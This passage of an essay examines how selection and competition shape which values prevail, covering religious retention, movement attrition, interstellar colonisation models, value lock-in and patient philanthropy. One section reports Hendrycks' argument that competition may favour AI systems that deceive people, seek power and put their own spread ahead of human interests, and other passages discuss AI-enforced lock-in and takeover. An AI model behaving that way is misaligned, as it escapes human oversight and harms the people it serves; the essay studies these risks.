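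Stark argues that most converts joined because friends or relatives already had. Christianity's bans on abortion and on killing newborns, and its duty to nurse the sick during epidemics, also helped it grow. Conversion removes the ceiling in the retention model, because people move into the group as well as out of it. But the church had to remain open to outsiders. The Marcionites, a rival Christian movement of the second century, refused baptism to anyone who would not give up sex and marriage. They spread widely for a time and then died out.

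Many successful movements became less strict as they grew. Methodists made up less than 3% of American church members in 1776 and about a third in 1850, according to estimates by Stark and Roger Finke. Their preachers rode from settlement to settlement on low pay, and members answered for their conduct in small weekly classes. As congregations grew richer, they acquired educated resident ministers and relaxed the classes, and their share of church members declined. Finke and Stark attribute the decline to this loss of strictness. John Wesley, Methodism's founder, had feared that the hard work and thrift religion encouraged would make people wealthy, and that wealth would then make them worldly.

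The Mormon church ended its support for new plural marriages in 1890, when the American government was seizing its property because of the practice. It had fewer than 200,000 members then and now counts more than 17 million, though it still asks them to give a tenth of their income and abstain from alcohol, tobacco and coffee. Dropping the demand that brought it into conflict with the state probably helped the church more than keeping it would have.

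### Attrition in secular movements

Secular value movements recruit mostly adults, so they resemble the Shakers more than the Amish. Few publish figures on how many people leave. In 2014, the research group now called Faunalytics surveyed more than 11,000 American adults and found about five former vegetarians and vegans for every current one. About a third of the former ones had abandoned the diet within three months.

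Effective altruism is a movement whose members try to use evidence to do as much good as they can, often by giving away a large part of their income. Joey Savoie, a charity founder in the movement, reported in 2018 that of 38 people he knew to have been involved five years earlier, more than half had dropped out or become much less active. Those who had been giving half of their income were more likely to have stayed than those giving a tenth, as the strict-church theory predicts, but the sample is very small and consists of one person's acquaintances. A later analysis tracked respondents to the movement's annual surveys by email address and estimated that about 60% stay for four or five years. Some who seemed to leave may only have changed their email address or stopped answering surveys.

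If 60% remain after four and a half years and the rate of loss is constant, about 11% leave each year. A movement of 10,000 people would need almost 1,100 recruits a year to stay the same size. About half of recruits would leave within six years, whereas only one in seven or eight young Haredim ever leaves.

A movement's income can hold steady while its active membership falls. Giving What We Can, founded in 2009, asks people to pledge at least 10% of their income for life. Its own evaluation of 2020 to 2022 found that fewer pledgers recorded donations as time passed, but those who continued gave more, which made up for the losses. Fewer than 1% of its donors gave half of the recorded money. A movement like this can keep its budget after losing most of its members, but losing a few rich donors can put it in serious trouble.

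People who stop giving may still support the cause, just as former Haredim often remain religious. Secular movements seldom try to raise children in their values, as churches with their own schools do, so they have little equivalent to the effort that parents put into teaching in Bisin and Verdier's model.

### The groups nobody remembers

The Amish number 421,200, so scholars study them. An equally strict sect that collapsed after ten years is unlikely to appear in a comparison of strict and lenient groups, and this survivorship bias can make strictness look safer than it is.

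Suppose founders start 100 strict sects and 100 lenient ones. A century later, 5 strict sects survive with 10,000 members each, and 60 lenient ones survive with 500 each. The strict sects have more members in total, 50,000 against 30,000, but a new strict sect had a 95% chance of failure, against 40% for a lenient one. Someone who compared only the survivors would find that the strict sects were 20 times as large, and might advise a new sect to be strict without accounting for the higher risk of failure.

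Sosis's study avoids part of this problem by including communes that failed. For religious movements in general, no complete list of failures exists.

### Strictness and maximising

A strict church usually sets a high minimum for its members and expels or shuns those who fall below it, rather than asking for as much as possible. An Amish family, for example, can comply fully with the rule against owning a car, and gains nothing by avoiding cars more strictly than the rule requires. In Schmidtz's terms, this is closer to satisficing with a high aspiration level than to maximising. In Iannaccone's theory, too, demands help only up to a point, because each further sacrifice burdens committed members and eventually there are no free-riders left to drive away.

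The Amish also pursue several values at once. They want farmland, large families, peaceful congregations and distance from the outside world, and they start new settlements when these become hard to combine. Haredi men's devotion to study is closer to the pursuit of a single value, but their communities also treat having many children as a religious duty, and most women earn wages. If every adult had put study before marriage and work, these communities would have few children.

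The Shakers required celibacy and so gave up having children. This made them much stricter than the Amish in the respect that mattered most for their numbers.

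## Arguments that competition will favour values of expansion

The Shakers kept to their value of celibacy, so later generations descended from people who had children. Several writers expect something similar on a much larger scale if our descendants, human or artificial, settle other stars. Those who care most about expanding would claim the resources, and everyone else would live on what was left. Nobody has observed an interstellar colony, so all claims about which values would win there are deduced from assumptions. A few of these assumptions have parallels in history or biology, but others, such as how few resources a colony would need to defend itself, are guesses.

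### The front of the wave

Hanson's *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (1998) models a wave of colonists spreading outward from a single source. Small craft, called seeds, land at "oases" such as stars, grow colonies there and launch more seeds. Whoever arrives first keeps the oasis, because nobody can enforce property rights over places that light takes years to reach. Each colony makes its own decisions, and the colonists' values either differ from the start or can change along the way.

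Under those assumptions, the front eventually belongs to the lineages with the highest average speed, counting the time they spend at each stop. Suppose a colony that has grown for s years has resources R(s), each seed costs C to launch, and A seeds must set out for one to survive the journey. The colony then founds an average of

G = R(s)/(C × A)

new colonies. If G were above 1 at the front, a colony could launch a little sooner, still replace itself, and pull ahead. At a stable front, G is therefore exactly 1: however many seeds a colony launches, an average of one survives.

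For example, suppose oases are 10 light-years apart and seeds travel at half the speed of light. One seed in 1,024 survives, and a new colony starts with enough resources for one seed and doubles them every ten years. It needs ten doublings, or 100 years, to replace itself, and the flight takes another 20, so the front advances 10 light-years every 120 years. A colony that uses a tenth of its final resources for music or comfort has to grow for about a year and a half longer. After 10,000 hops, roughly the width of our galaxy, a lineage that does this at every stop is about 15,000 years behind one that puts everything into seeds, and the oases on its path are already occupied.

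Colonists at the front would devote enormous resources to anything that helped seeds survive. Suppose the danger per light-year is constant and one in 1,024 unshielded seeds survives the trip. A shield that halves the danger raises survival to one in 32, so a shielded seed is worth up to 32 times the resources of a plain one. Hanson infers that colonists far from the origin would come to value mainly whatever kept them at the front. Few would stay behind, and any stragglers would hurry to catch up.

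Hanson's model allows for an untouched star like ours in a large region without visible activity. Astronomers see no visitors, no strong signals from nearby stars, and no sign that anyone there captures even 1% of a star's light. These observations fit the model, but they would also fit a universe without colonists. A sharper test is whether resources that could support very fast growth are unexpectedly scarce, which the model predicts because colonists would already have used them. Hanson wrote that checking his model against observations needed more work.

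Selection could also work against expansionist values. Hanson quotes the astronomer Michael Papagiannis, who expected the limits of growth to eliminate civilisations that could not give up material expansion. The astronomers Carl Sagan and William Newman thought aggressive civilisations would destroy themselves with their own weapons before they got far. On both views, peaceful civilisations would be the ones to settle the galaxy. Which side is right depends on whether slow colonists lose more by arriving late than ruthless ones lose by fighting, and no one has data on either.

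### What competition might remove

In 2004 the philosopher Nick Bostrom described how evolution might keep producing complex, intelligent organisation while eliminating everything people care about. In one of his scenarios, human minds copied onto computers hand over more and more of their thinking to specialised programs that do it better, until the economy is still busy but nobody in it feels anything. In another, minds that only work displace minds that also make jokes, fall in love and go dancing. Some of these pleasures might survive as extravagant displays of ability, like a peacock's tail, unless future minds found more efficient ways to prove what they could do.

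Assadi, in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, notes that digital workers might become more productive through greater joy in their work or greater fear of doing it badly. Selection for output alone would not favour one over the other. Bostrom's scenarios also require that enjoyment or consciousness use resources a competitor could save. Nobody knows whether an unconscious mind could do everything a conscious one does, let alone with fewer resources.

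### Selection within and between civilisations

Jim Buhler, who studies the long-term future, generalised Hanson's argument in 2023. Some values lead their holders to expand more than other values do, so he expects those values, which he calls "grabby", to be over-represented among the civilisations and AI systems with the most resources.

Buhler distinguishes two levels of selection. Within a civilisation, groups with grabbier values gain resources and influence at the expense of the rest. Between civilisations, the fastest to expand ends up with the most territory. If a civilisation fixes its values early, only selection between civilisations remains. If it doesn't, Buhler thinks selection within it matters far more, because the many groups competing inside one civilisation leave much more room for selection than a few civilisations do.

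He considers the thesis almost trivially true but is unsure how strong the effect is. It may be very weak between civilisations. Suppose one civilisation spreads at 99.9% of the speed of light and a less eager one at 99%. Over a billion light-years, the first arrives about 9 million years earlier. If civilisations arise tens or hundreds of millions of years apart, when they start will usually matter more than how eager they are to expand.

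Buhler also argues that concern about suffering is a handicap. Someone who wants to fill space with something good has a reason to claim as much of it as possible. Someone who mainly wants to prevent suffering has less reason to settle an empty galaxy, where nobody suffers, and may hesitate because settlers could bring suffering with them.

The same concern may rule out useful methods. If the most advanced technology can only be developed using computer processes that suffer, civilisations that refuse to create them will fall behind those that don't mind. If other methods are about as fast, refusing will put a civilisation at little disadvantage. Some people who care about suffering might also expand in order to claim galaxies before others fill them with suffering. The size of the handicap depends on how much these scruples slow a civilisation down and how many people would act on them,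 and there are no data on either.

### Expand first, enjoy later

Carl Shulman, another researcher on the long-term future, had already answered much of this argument in 2012. He imagined two neighbouring civilisations in an otherwise empty universe. The Eudaimonians want to use star systems to create large numbers of rich, happy lives, while the Locusts want only to expand as fast as possible. If the Eudaimonians stopped to create these lives at every star, the Locusts would take almost everything. But the Eudaimonians can expand just as fast and wait until they reach the most distant galaxies available before creating happy lives.

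The Eudaimonians' aim of creating happy lives would barely slow their expansion. A probe that can cross space, copy itself and build launch sites needs a sophisticated AI, astronomical records and a vast technical library. Shulman guessed that instructions to create happy lives later might add one part in a billion to this stored information. The storage would be a small part of the probe, next to its fuel, engines and machinery, so the instructions might slow it by only one part in a trillion. When the Locusts had travelled 10 billion light-years, the Eudaimonians would be 0.01 light-years behind, a distance light covers in less than four days. The instructions could be even shorter if the probe only had to obey orders sent later.

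In an infinite universe full of unclaimed stars, even this penalty would be too much, because the faster probes would eventually get far enough ahead to surround the slower ones. But the universe is expanding, and probes can reach only the galaxies within some billions of light-years, because more distant ones recede too fast. Expansion therefore ends before such a small difference matters.

A simple calculation shows how much depends on the size of the penalty. Suppose the two civilisations set out at the same moment from points 10 light-years apart, fly in straight lines through each other's territory, and can reach everything within 10 billion light-years. Being closer to a target gives the slower side a head start of at most 10 light-years. If it loses more than that on the way, it arrives second. Let ε be the fraction of speed it gives up, R the reach and d the distance between the starting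 points. As long as εR is no greater than d, its share of the reachable volume is very nearly

1/2 − 3εR/(8d).

Beyond that point, its share is about (d/(2εR))³.

| Speed given up | Distance lost over 10 billion light-years | Slower side's share |
|---|---|---|
| One part in a trillion | 0.01 light-years | 49.96% |
| One part in 10 billion | 1 light-year | 46% |
| One part in a billion | 10 light-years | 12.5% |
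| One part in 100 million | 100 light-years | about 0.01% |
| One part in 100 | 100 million light-years | almost nothing |

Chance would weaken these results. Shulman pointed out that meteorites, exploding stars and uneven distances between stars would all disturb the race. If luck commonly shifted arrival times by 1,000 years, a lag of 100 years would seldom decide who got a galaxy. Even so, his reply holds only for aims that slow expansion by much less than 1%.

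Shulman expected the Eudaimonians to join at first in the waste of resources on speed that Hanson described, as long as the extra speed won more resources for happy lives than it used up. As the reachable universe filled, fewer new colonies would be left to win, and the Eudaimonians would have no reason to burn the last stars they reached. If the two sides split the universe evenly and wasted nothing, the result could be half as good as a Eudaimonian monopoly.

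This reply applies to only some of the Locusts' rivals. The Eudaimonians always want more happy lives, so every galaxy is useful to them, and they have reason to expand first so that they can create more of them later. A community that would be content with a thousand happy worlds has no such reason to expand quickly. It might get everything it wanted and still hold a negligible share of the universe, and its safety would depend on its neighbours. Shulman's argument therefore implies that a far-sighted maximiser of happy lives can compete equally with a maximiser of territory, but gives little reason to think that a satisficer can.

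### Where the plan could fail

Mutation could turn Eudaimonian probes into Locusts. But computers can compare redundant copies of a file and correct errors, so they can copy instructions far more accurately than organisms copy genes. Suppose a line of probes copies itself 10,000 times. If the goal changes in one copy out of 10,000, about 63% of such lines will have a different goal by the end. If it changes in one out of a billion, only 0.001% will.

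Selection also can't favour the mutants while both types are expanding as fast as they can, because they behave in the same way. The danger comes when the Eudaimonians stop expanding and the mutants continue. Accurate copying may not be enough to keep values stable, because a machine that learns might interpret the same instructions differently after a billion years of experience.

Defence is a harder problem, because settlers may have to spend everything on weapons or lose their stars. Suppose each system produces 100 units of resources, a Locust neighbour puts all 100 into an attack, and the defenders need one unit for every three the attacker spends. The Eudaimonians can defend themselves with about 33 units and devote the other 67 to happy lives. If defence takes as many resources as attack, they have nothing left over. If ten Locust systems attack together, even the three-to-one advantage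 is too small. When a critic brought up the resources needed for defence, Shulman replied that interstellar distances are very large. At worst, he thought, owners could use their resources quickly instead of waiting trillions of years for colder conditions, which would let them get more computation from the same energy.

Hanson accepted Shulman's reasoning provided the Eudaimonians were patient. They would have to compete as aggressively as everyone else, and use a star for their own ends only once it was too far behind the front to affect the race. He thought this would take a lot of foresight and self-control. Shulman answered that programming self-control into a probe is a different problem from finding a person who has it. Someone would still have to build such probes, and might prefer to enjoy nearby resources instead. Some writers argue that selection favours patience, in which case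 this obstacle might shrink with time.

A ban on some means of expanding is different, because its holders cannot postpone it. The Eudaimonians can postpone building a paradise until the race is over, but a promise never to create suffering probes or destroy inhabited worlds binds them during the race. If keeping the promise slowed them by 1%, and the two sides again started 10 light-years apart, the Eudaimonians would end up with a region only about 1,000 light-years across. In the envelope game, a player gained a partner's trust by refusing to weigh the temptation to defect. Strangers racing towards empty galaxies have less use for partners, although groups with rival values might trade concessions if they could trust each other.

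### Selection before anyone leaves home

In a 2025 review, Maxime Riché considered a much earlier stage of selection, which determines the people or other agents who will most influence a space-faring civilisation. On Earth, these might be the ten or the ten thousand most influential people in AI. He describes them as the winners of a series of contests between chemistries of life, planets, species, regions, states, companies and finally individuals. Each contest has few winners, which narrows the range of traits that the final group can have. Riché expects these final winners to be highly intelligent, good at working with others and probably drawn to power or status.

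He adds that evolution may produce similar minds on different planets. Creatures elsewhere would also need to find food and protect their young, and many of the conditions that make cooperation advantageous on Earth could exist there. The comparison matters to him because he had earlier estimated that if humanity never spread into space, other civilisations would take at least 84% of the resources it would otherwise have claimed.

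The contests in this series select for very different traits. A planet's size may affect whether intelligent life arises, but it is little evidence of whether its inhabitants will pursue one value or many. The later contests, between companies and individuals, bear more directly on values, but someone who seeks power may want it for almost any purpose. Riché calls his account of the winners' traits speculative and leaves the arguments against his thesis for elsewhere. His examples all come from one planet, so they cannot show how often the same traits would win on others.

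### Would selection have enough time?

Hanson's argument assumes that colonisation has gone on long enough for selection to determine who is at the front. A rare type with a steady 1% advantage takes hundreds of generations to grow to half of a population. Colonists who crossed the galaxy in hops of 10 light-years would go through about 10,000 generations.

A civilisation might instead launch all its colony ships directly from home. In Forethought's essay *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), the philosopher William MacAskill estimates that the sun produces enough energy in minutes or hours to send small craft, at close to the speed of light, to every star system in the Milky Way and to the galaxies beyond. If one civilisation did this, most colonies would belong to the first few generations, so there would be few rounds of selection at the frontier. The outcome would depend mainly on the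 values of whoever controlled the launches.

Selection on human values may be unusually weak now. Assadi observes that many countries restrict nuclear power more heavily than fossil fuels, although relaxing the restrictions would probably help them compete. He gives two reasons why selection may strengthen. First, income cannot grow forever on a fixed stock of resources, and once it stops growing, a rising population could return people to subsistence. Second, technology now changes so fast that a practice can become obsolete before selection has had time to spread it. If innovation slowed, practices would stay advantageous for longer.

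Selection could work much faster among AI systems. In 2023 the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks argued that they already meet the conditions for natural selection. He expected competing companies and militaries to adopt systems that get results with little supervision. He thought this would favour systems that deceive people, gain power and put their own spread ahead of human interests.

AI systems could spread without wanting to. If a firm replaces a cautious program with a ruthless one because the ruthless one makes more money, ruthlessness becomes more common. However, people choose which programs to copy, much as breeders chose tame dogs, and can favour caution if they can recognise and afford it. Hendrycks proposed giving AI systems better motives, restricting what they can do, and building institutions that reward cooperation. His argument relies on general evolutionary reasoning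 and analogies, and he gives no measurements of how fast harmful traits spread among AI systems.

### Three ways to stop an unchosen future

Hanson (2008) argues that which kinds of descendants prevail depends on how strongly they coordinate during a crucial era. Genes coordinate within a body and animals within a tribe, but both compete on larger scales.

Assadi calls a future "evolutionary" if competition takes the world in a direction that almost nobody would have chosen. His main historical example is the rise of farming. Farmers got more food from each piece of land, so they could support larger populations, and over thousands of years they displaced most hunter-gatherers or forced them to farm too. Yet early farmers were more malnourished and had more disease. The example is some evidence that competition can spread a way of life that makes people worse off. It does not show that competition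 spread a desire to expand, because a farming village could outgrow its neighbours without anyone in it wanting to.

Assadi identifies three conditions that could prevent such a future:

- A world government could ban practices that bring a competitive advantage but that people don't want.
- Strong coordination could do the same without a central authority. In the 1970s, the fishers of Alanya in Turkey divided their waters into numbered spots, drew lots for them and moved along one spot each day, and they enforced the system themselves.
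- A strong defensive advantage could let a group ignore its competitors. Before farmers had good enough ships to reach them, some hunter-gatherers on remote islands faced no competition from farmers at all.

New technology could help or hinder each of these. Rival states might build machines together to enforce their treaties, for example, but each would have to trust that the other had not sabotaged the design. In a 2015 programming contest, entrants wrote harmless-looking software for checking that a country was dismantling its nuclear weapons. The winning program could give a positive result for an object with very little nuclear material in it, so a cheating country could have got credit for dismantling weapons it still had.

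If an evolutionary future is inevitable when all three conditions are absent, its probability is at least

P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination, given no world government) × P(no strong defensive advantage, given neither of the others).

If each of these probabilities is one half, the product is 12.5%. If each is 20%, it is 0.8%, and if each is 80%, it is about 51%. Someone who puts the risk below 1% therefore has to be fairly confident that at least one of the conditions will hold. If there is also a 20% chance that humanity first goes extinct or loses control to AI, the 12.5% falls to 10%.

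The 12.5% figure is a minimum because a condition can hold without preventing an evolutionary future. A world government might allow the competition to continue, or break up after a million years. But the figure is only a minimum if, as Assadi assumes, nothing else would prevent such a future. If a fourth safeguard worked 40% of the time when the other three failed, the figure would fall to 7.5%. Assadi also uses one half for convenience and does not argue for any particular probabilities. His calculation does not show which values would prevail in an unchosen future, or whether that future would be bad.

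### Locking values in

Selection would also stop if someone fixed a society's values or institutions so firmly that competition could no longer change them, a state known as lock-in. MacAskill thinks this could happen within decades if people develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do almost all human work at least as well as people.

He imagines a dominant state that wants its constitution to last for ever. It trains an AGI to understand and enforce the constitution, gives it control over the police and the army, and stores copies in many places. As the working systems learn and change, it regularly reloads the original to check that they have kept the same goals. Two rival countries could use a similar method to make a treaty permanent, if each could verify what the other's machines would do.

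MacAskill describes other changes that could make values last. Immortal rulers would not need successors, and people who could design their children or their digital workers could choose the next generation's values. People might also alter their own minds to make a belief permanent. Once people had discovered nearly every possible technology, new inventions would no longer upset the balance of power. A single dominant power would have no rivals to fear, and if star systems were easy to defend, their first owners could keep them indefinitely.

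Rulers would not need all of this at the start. A government secure for 10 years might use that time to secure the next 20, and then the next 40. MacAskill calls this reaching "lock-in escape velocity". How long the government lasts depends on whether its risk of losing power keeps falling. If the risk is 10% in each period, and each period is twice as long as the one before, the government has a 35% chance of lasting about 10,000 years and a 12% chance of lasting about 10 million. If the risk starts at 10% and halves with each period, its chance of never losing power is about 81%.

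Lock-in favours whoever is in power when it happens, whether they are maximisers or satisficers. A regime could lock in a modest standard of living for everyone as easily as expansion across the galaxy. But people have to gain power before they can lock anything in, and selection may affect who does. MacAskill cites the US constitution as an example of values that have lasted for more than two centuries, though it has changed considerably, and no institution has ever had AGI to enforce its values. His mechanisms for lock-in are reasoned proposals about future technology, and their reliability over thousands of years is unknown.

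In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* (2022), a review of MacAskill's earlier book *What We Owe the Future*, Hanson had objected that immortality guarantees neither stable values nor power over others. Firms, cities and nations can outlive their members, yet their values often change, and software decays as people modify it. Immortals could also go on competing with each other. Hanson thought a permanent takeover would require one AI system to improve extremely fast and leave everyone else behind, and he doubted this would happen.

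In his later essay, MacAskill partly answers this with a specific defence against gradual change, which is to reload an original copy. He also argues that even a small lead could become decisive if AI speeds up technological progress. But the defence works only if the original judges new situations as its makers would have wanted, which nobody can test over a million years.

Hanson added that even a power that ruled Earth's civilisation for a very long time would face competition from expanding aliens in roughly a billion years. In the book, MacAskill had favoured institutions strong enough to limit competition between values while people worked out which were best. Hanson was more worried that these institutions, meant to prevent lock-in, might themselves fix values permanently. He guessed that values would converge much faster under central regulators than under competition.

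## Arguments that patient and altruistic movements will gain influence

Shulman's Eudaimonians could keep up with the Locusts because they were willing to wait for what they wanted. In 2013 the AI researcher Paul Christiano argued more generally that selection favours patience, and that patient people mostly want things that are good for others too. If he is right, competition will tend to make the future more altruistic than the present.

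### Christiano's argument

Christiano argues that each generation creates the next, so if each generation's values guide what it creates, the people who care most about the future will have the most influence on it. For example, patient investors accumulate more wealth, and people who care about later generations may have more children. Someone who cares how a country will be governed in 100 years will use their political influence for that rather than for immediate victories.

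He then argues that selection favours patience, not selfishness. Anyone with plans for the distant future needs to survive, gather resources and hold off rivals, whether they want to fill the universe with happy people or with copies of themselves. Preferences about one's own near future lose influence over time because the people who hold them use up their resources now.

History does not look like this, and Christiano gives two reasons. First, animals do not plan backwards from distant goals, so they evolved direct urges that lead them to multiply. Similarly, organisations that value growth for its own sake seem to grow, while those that want it only as a means seem to struggle to pursue it without compromising their values. Second, people pass on their values badly. Children form their own, and a foundation drifts towards the values of the people it can hire. Christiano thought machine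 intelligence could remove both obstacles, since its makers could choose their successors' values directly.

The last step, about what patient people want, is the weakest because it relies on Christiano's impressions, which he says come mostly from academics and intellectuals. He thinks that people reason in a more socially praiseworthy way about the far future, that most would rather reflect than settle their values in haste, and that even those who favour their own nation or family usually care about fairness. He guessed that, by his standards, a future based on a bargain among everyone's long-term preferences would be perhaps 10 times worse than one that followed his own values, but probably not 1,000 times worse.

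Christiano also expects altruists to account for most of the good in the world even if they control only 1% of its resources, because selfish people have little reason to create large, happy populations.

### How patience turns into wealth

The argument is easiest to make precise for savings. Suppose a patient group starts with 1% of all wealth and its wealth grows by 5% a year, while everyone else's grows by 3%. By the same reasoning as for a steady advantage in fitness, the patient group owns half of everything after

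n = ln 99 / ln(1.05/1.03) ≈ 4.595 / 0.01923 ≈ 239 years.

After the first century, the group has only 6.5% of all wealth. A group that started with a millionth would need about 718 years to reach half.

Differences in spending alone can produce such a gap in growth rates. *Dynamic public good provision under time preference heterogeneity* (Trammell 2024) gives a standard formula: if each doubling of spending is worth the same to a household, it should spend a fraction of its wealth each year equal to its rate of impatience, the yearly percentage by which it discounts later benefits. If everyone earns 6%, a household with an impatience of 3% spends 3% of its wealth each year, so its wealth grows by about 3%, while the wealth of a household with an impatience of 1% grows by about 5%. The gap stays at two points if the return changes, because both households earn the same return.

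Trammell cites economics papers from 1980 to 1985 which found that the most patient members of a society can eventually hold all the wealth or do all the consuming. Meanwhile, interest rates fall as patient people lend to impatient ones. The result does not depend on what the patient people want the money for.

The formula implies that a household with no impatience should spend nothing in any year, so it could end up owning almost everything without ever using it. In practice, even a perfectly patient saver has reasons to spend. *Estimating the philanthropic discount rate* lists four: humanity may go extinct, someone may seize the money, its managers' values may drift, or the opportunities to do good may change.

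### Waiting to give

Patient philanthropy is the idea that donors should invest their money and give it away much later, perhaps after centuries. Trammell (2020) concluded in *Discounting for patient philanthropists* that patient donors should invest most of their resources in most circumstances. As he told Wiblin, Lempel and Harris (2020) in a podcast interview, American shares have returned an average of more than 7% a year after inflation over the past century. Another century at that rate would multiply a fund roughly a thousandfold.

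A fund's influence depends more on its share of the world's wealth than on its absolute size, and that share rises only if the fund's returns exceed the world's economic growth. If they exceed it by two percentage points a year, a small fund's share grows about 52-fold in 200 years. A fund that began with a millionth of the world's wealth would then own about one part in 19,000.

Trammell attributes this opportunity to other people's impatience, and illustrates it with land. A 100-year lease costs about 90% as much as buying the land. Someone who buys land and sells a 100-year lease on it has therefore bought its use from year 100 onwards for about a tenth of the full price. If the same relationship held for longer leases, its use from year 200 onwards would cost about 1% of the full price.

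Patient donors lose part of this advantage when they support the same causes as impatient ones. Suppose two donors support a hospital over two decades. Money earns no interest, and each doubling of a decade's budget is worth the same. The impatient donor has $120 million and gives the second decade half as much weight as the first. The patient donor has $80 million and weighs both decades equally. Alone, the impatient donor would spend $80 million in the first decade and $40 million in the second. But the impatient donor knows that the patient one will provide for the second decade, and so spends all $120 million in the first. The patient donor then does best to spend all $80 million in the second. Each decade receives $40 million more than the impatient donor alone would have given it, so half of the patient donor's money has in effect gone to the first decade. Trammell proves that impatient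 donors can also end up paying first, and patient ones later, in a more general model.

Governments can also pass laws that make patient donors spend sooner. In 2021, two American senators proposed spending requirements for donor-advised funds, accounts that hold money for later charitable giving. According to Trammell, if impatient donors provide most of a cause's funding, a minimum spending rate can harm a patient donor almost as much as confiscation.

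*Two arguments against patient philanthropy* considers giving money to poor people and letting them invest it. At 7% a year, $10 billion would grow to $8.68 trillion in a century, whether the donor or the recipients held it. If the recipients would rather spend it now, a donor who keeps it invested overrides their judgement. Trammell thinks people discount their own future welfare, and their descendants' welfare even more, so a donor who counts everyone equally should wait longer to spend than the recipients would. Even if giving now does more good, a movement that gives its money away stops gaining influence through investment.

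### Losing the money or the purpose

Trammell told Wiblin and colleagues that he had looked briefly at foundations and other institutions from the past thousand years. He tentatively estimated a combined rate of expropriation and value drift of 0.5% a year for those that were meant to last and had fairly well-defined values, which implies an average life of about 200 years. At that rate, a single fund has about a 30% chance of lasting 239 years with its purpose intact.

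A group with many funds can survive the loss of some, but the lost money usually goes to someone else, much as children who leave a strict church join the rest of the population. The formula for a strict group's eventual share applies here too. If the patient group loses 0.5% of its wealth to others each year, it reaches half of all wealth after about 354 years instead of 239, and its share levels off at

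(1.05 × 0.995 − 1.03)/(1.05 − 1.03) ≈ 74%.

If patient funds grow two percentage points a year faster than others, a loss of about 1.9% a year cancels their advantage. They therefore gain share only if they last more than about 50 years on average.

The estimate of 0.5% could easily be too low. Trammell left out family trusts, which have tended to do badly, because he thought a large professional foundation would not resemble one. Muslim donors also founded many thousands of perpetual charities, known as waqfs, but few have survived.

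It can also be hard to tell whether an institution has kept its purpose. ScotsCare has helped poor Scots in London for about 400 years, but its founder may have cared about poverty in general and chosen them as the most urgent case of the time. Trammell found clearer drift in medieval religious orders, some of which took vows of poverty and had palaces 200 years later. Reformers often founded stricter branches, but the original order kept the money.

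Mismanagement is a smaller drain, according to the best available figures. *The Quick (Spending) and the Dead*, an essay in the *Vanderbilt Law Review*, reports that a foundation's administrative expenses rise by about 12%, relative to its grants, when its last living donor dies. If a foundation gives away 5% of its assets each year and spends a tenth of that amount on administration, a 12% rise would take only another 0.06% of its assets a year. But managers who spend more on themselves may also start choosing different grants, which would not show up as overhead.

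When returns compound, volatility lowers typical growth by roughly half the variance of returns. This weakens Trammell's suggestion that patient investors can tolerate volatile investments, including ones bought with borrowed money, because they have time to recover from losses. A portfolio with an average return of 7% and a standard deviation of 20% typically grows by about 5% a year (0.07 − 0.2²/2). If its owner borrows an equal sum at 3% and invests that as well, the average return rises to 11% and the standard deviation to 40%, so typical growth falls to about 3% (0.11 − 0.4²/2). The patient investor would then grow no faster than the impatient group in the savings example. Past returns may also mislead, because the best-known figures come from stock markets that survived, unlike Russia's, which went to zero.

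Some donors hope for much faster growth. In Forethought's *Should Philanthropists Save Their Money for the Intelligence Explosion?*, William MacAskill and Tom Davidson suggest that a donor who expects AI to transform the economy could plausibly earn 10 to 100 times their investment. A hundredfold gain relative to everyone else would raise a group's share of all wealth from 1% to about half. But anyone who had bet correctly on AI would gain, whether or not they were patient. MacAskill and Davidson also discuss how donors might guard against changes in their own values, for example by irrevocably giving the money to independent foundations bound by a constitution.

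### Why haven't patient groups already won?

Hanson's *Long Legacies And Fights In A Competitive Universe* notes that nations, religions, firms and families have long competed to make the future resemble them. If patience were such an advantage, the winners should save heavily. But returns on investment have stayed well above economic growth, which suggests that most large groups neglect cheap opportunities to buy future influence.

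Hanson considers three explanations. The first is that genes still control how much people discount the future. A child carries half of each parent's genes, so selection would lead a parent to value a benefit to the child about half as much as the same benefit to themselves. Hanson thinks this halving per generation roughly matches actual rates of return. Over a 30-year generation, it amounts to a discount of about 2.3% a year.

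The second explanation is that people are bad at carrying out long-term plans and good at stealing. Projects costing more than a billion dollars take up 8% of world production, and they usually run late, exceed their budgets and cost more than they are worth. Groups may therefore have learned to invest in converts, children, prestige and war, which are harder for agents to mismanage or steal than accumulated money. The effort that strict religious groups put into raising children in the faith fits this explanation.

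The third explanation, which Hanson favours, is that cultures learn slowly and have not yet found a reliable way to hold assets for distant goals. If so, patience may pay off once someone finds one. But if the second explanation is right, patience will not pay off financially as long as people manage the money.

Hanson also doubts that altruists should act independently. Someone who wants to prevent the collapse of civilisation can work alone for the good of the world or as a loyal member of a nation or religion that would also suffer from it. The work may be the same, but the loyal member can draw on the trust and support of many others. People are also more motivated to join a fight than to help the world in general. And independent altruists may fail to plan for the rival groups that look for ways to undermine them.

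Hanson accepts that altruists may do better to mostly ignore existing groups if those groups really do neglect the distant future, as their low savings suggest. He does not compare the records of altruists who joined large groups with those of altruists who stayed outside. Joining also has a drawback that matters for Christiano's argument, because an altruist who strengthens an alliance helps it pursue all of its aims, including those unrelated to altruism.

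### Fanatics can wait too

In *Should we expect the future to be good?*, Crawford (2024) restates Christiano's argument as three premises: the people who care most about the long-term future, whom Crawford calls longtermists, will have the most influence over it; their values will be only modestly worse than Christiano's own; and if both are true, the future will be good. Crawford thinks nobody should be confident of any of these premises.

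The objection to the second premise is that many people who care strongly about the future are fanatics, such as ethnic supremacists and religious extremists. Crawford models how groups spread with the replicator equation,

dx/dt = x(f − f̄),

where x is a group's share of the population, f is the rate at which its values spread, and f̄ is the average rate for everyone. In one example, longtermists with values like Christiano's start at 1% and have a rate of 1.5, fanatics start at 0.2% and have a rate of 1.8, and everyone else has a rate of 1. A time step could be a year or a decade.

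| Time step | Longtermists like Christiano | Fanatics | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 0.2% | 98.8% |
| 4 | 7% | 4% | 89% |
| 8 | 20% | 44% | 36% |
| 12 | 12% | 85% | 3% |
| 20 | 1% | 99% | almost none |

The first group gains at everyone else's expense until the fanatics raise the average rate above 1.5. After that, the first group shrinks, although its own rate has not changed.

This example counts against the link between patience and altruism, but selection could still favour patience, since the fanatics may be just as patient. Trammell also sees a risk that one group with unusual values could use patient investment to take control, so he thinks everyone should consider when to spend, whatever their values.

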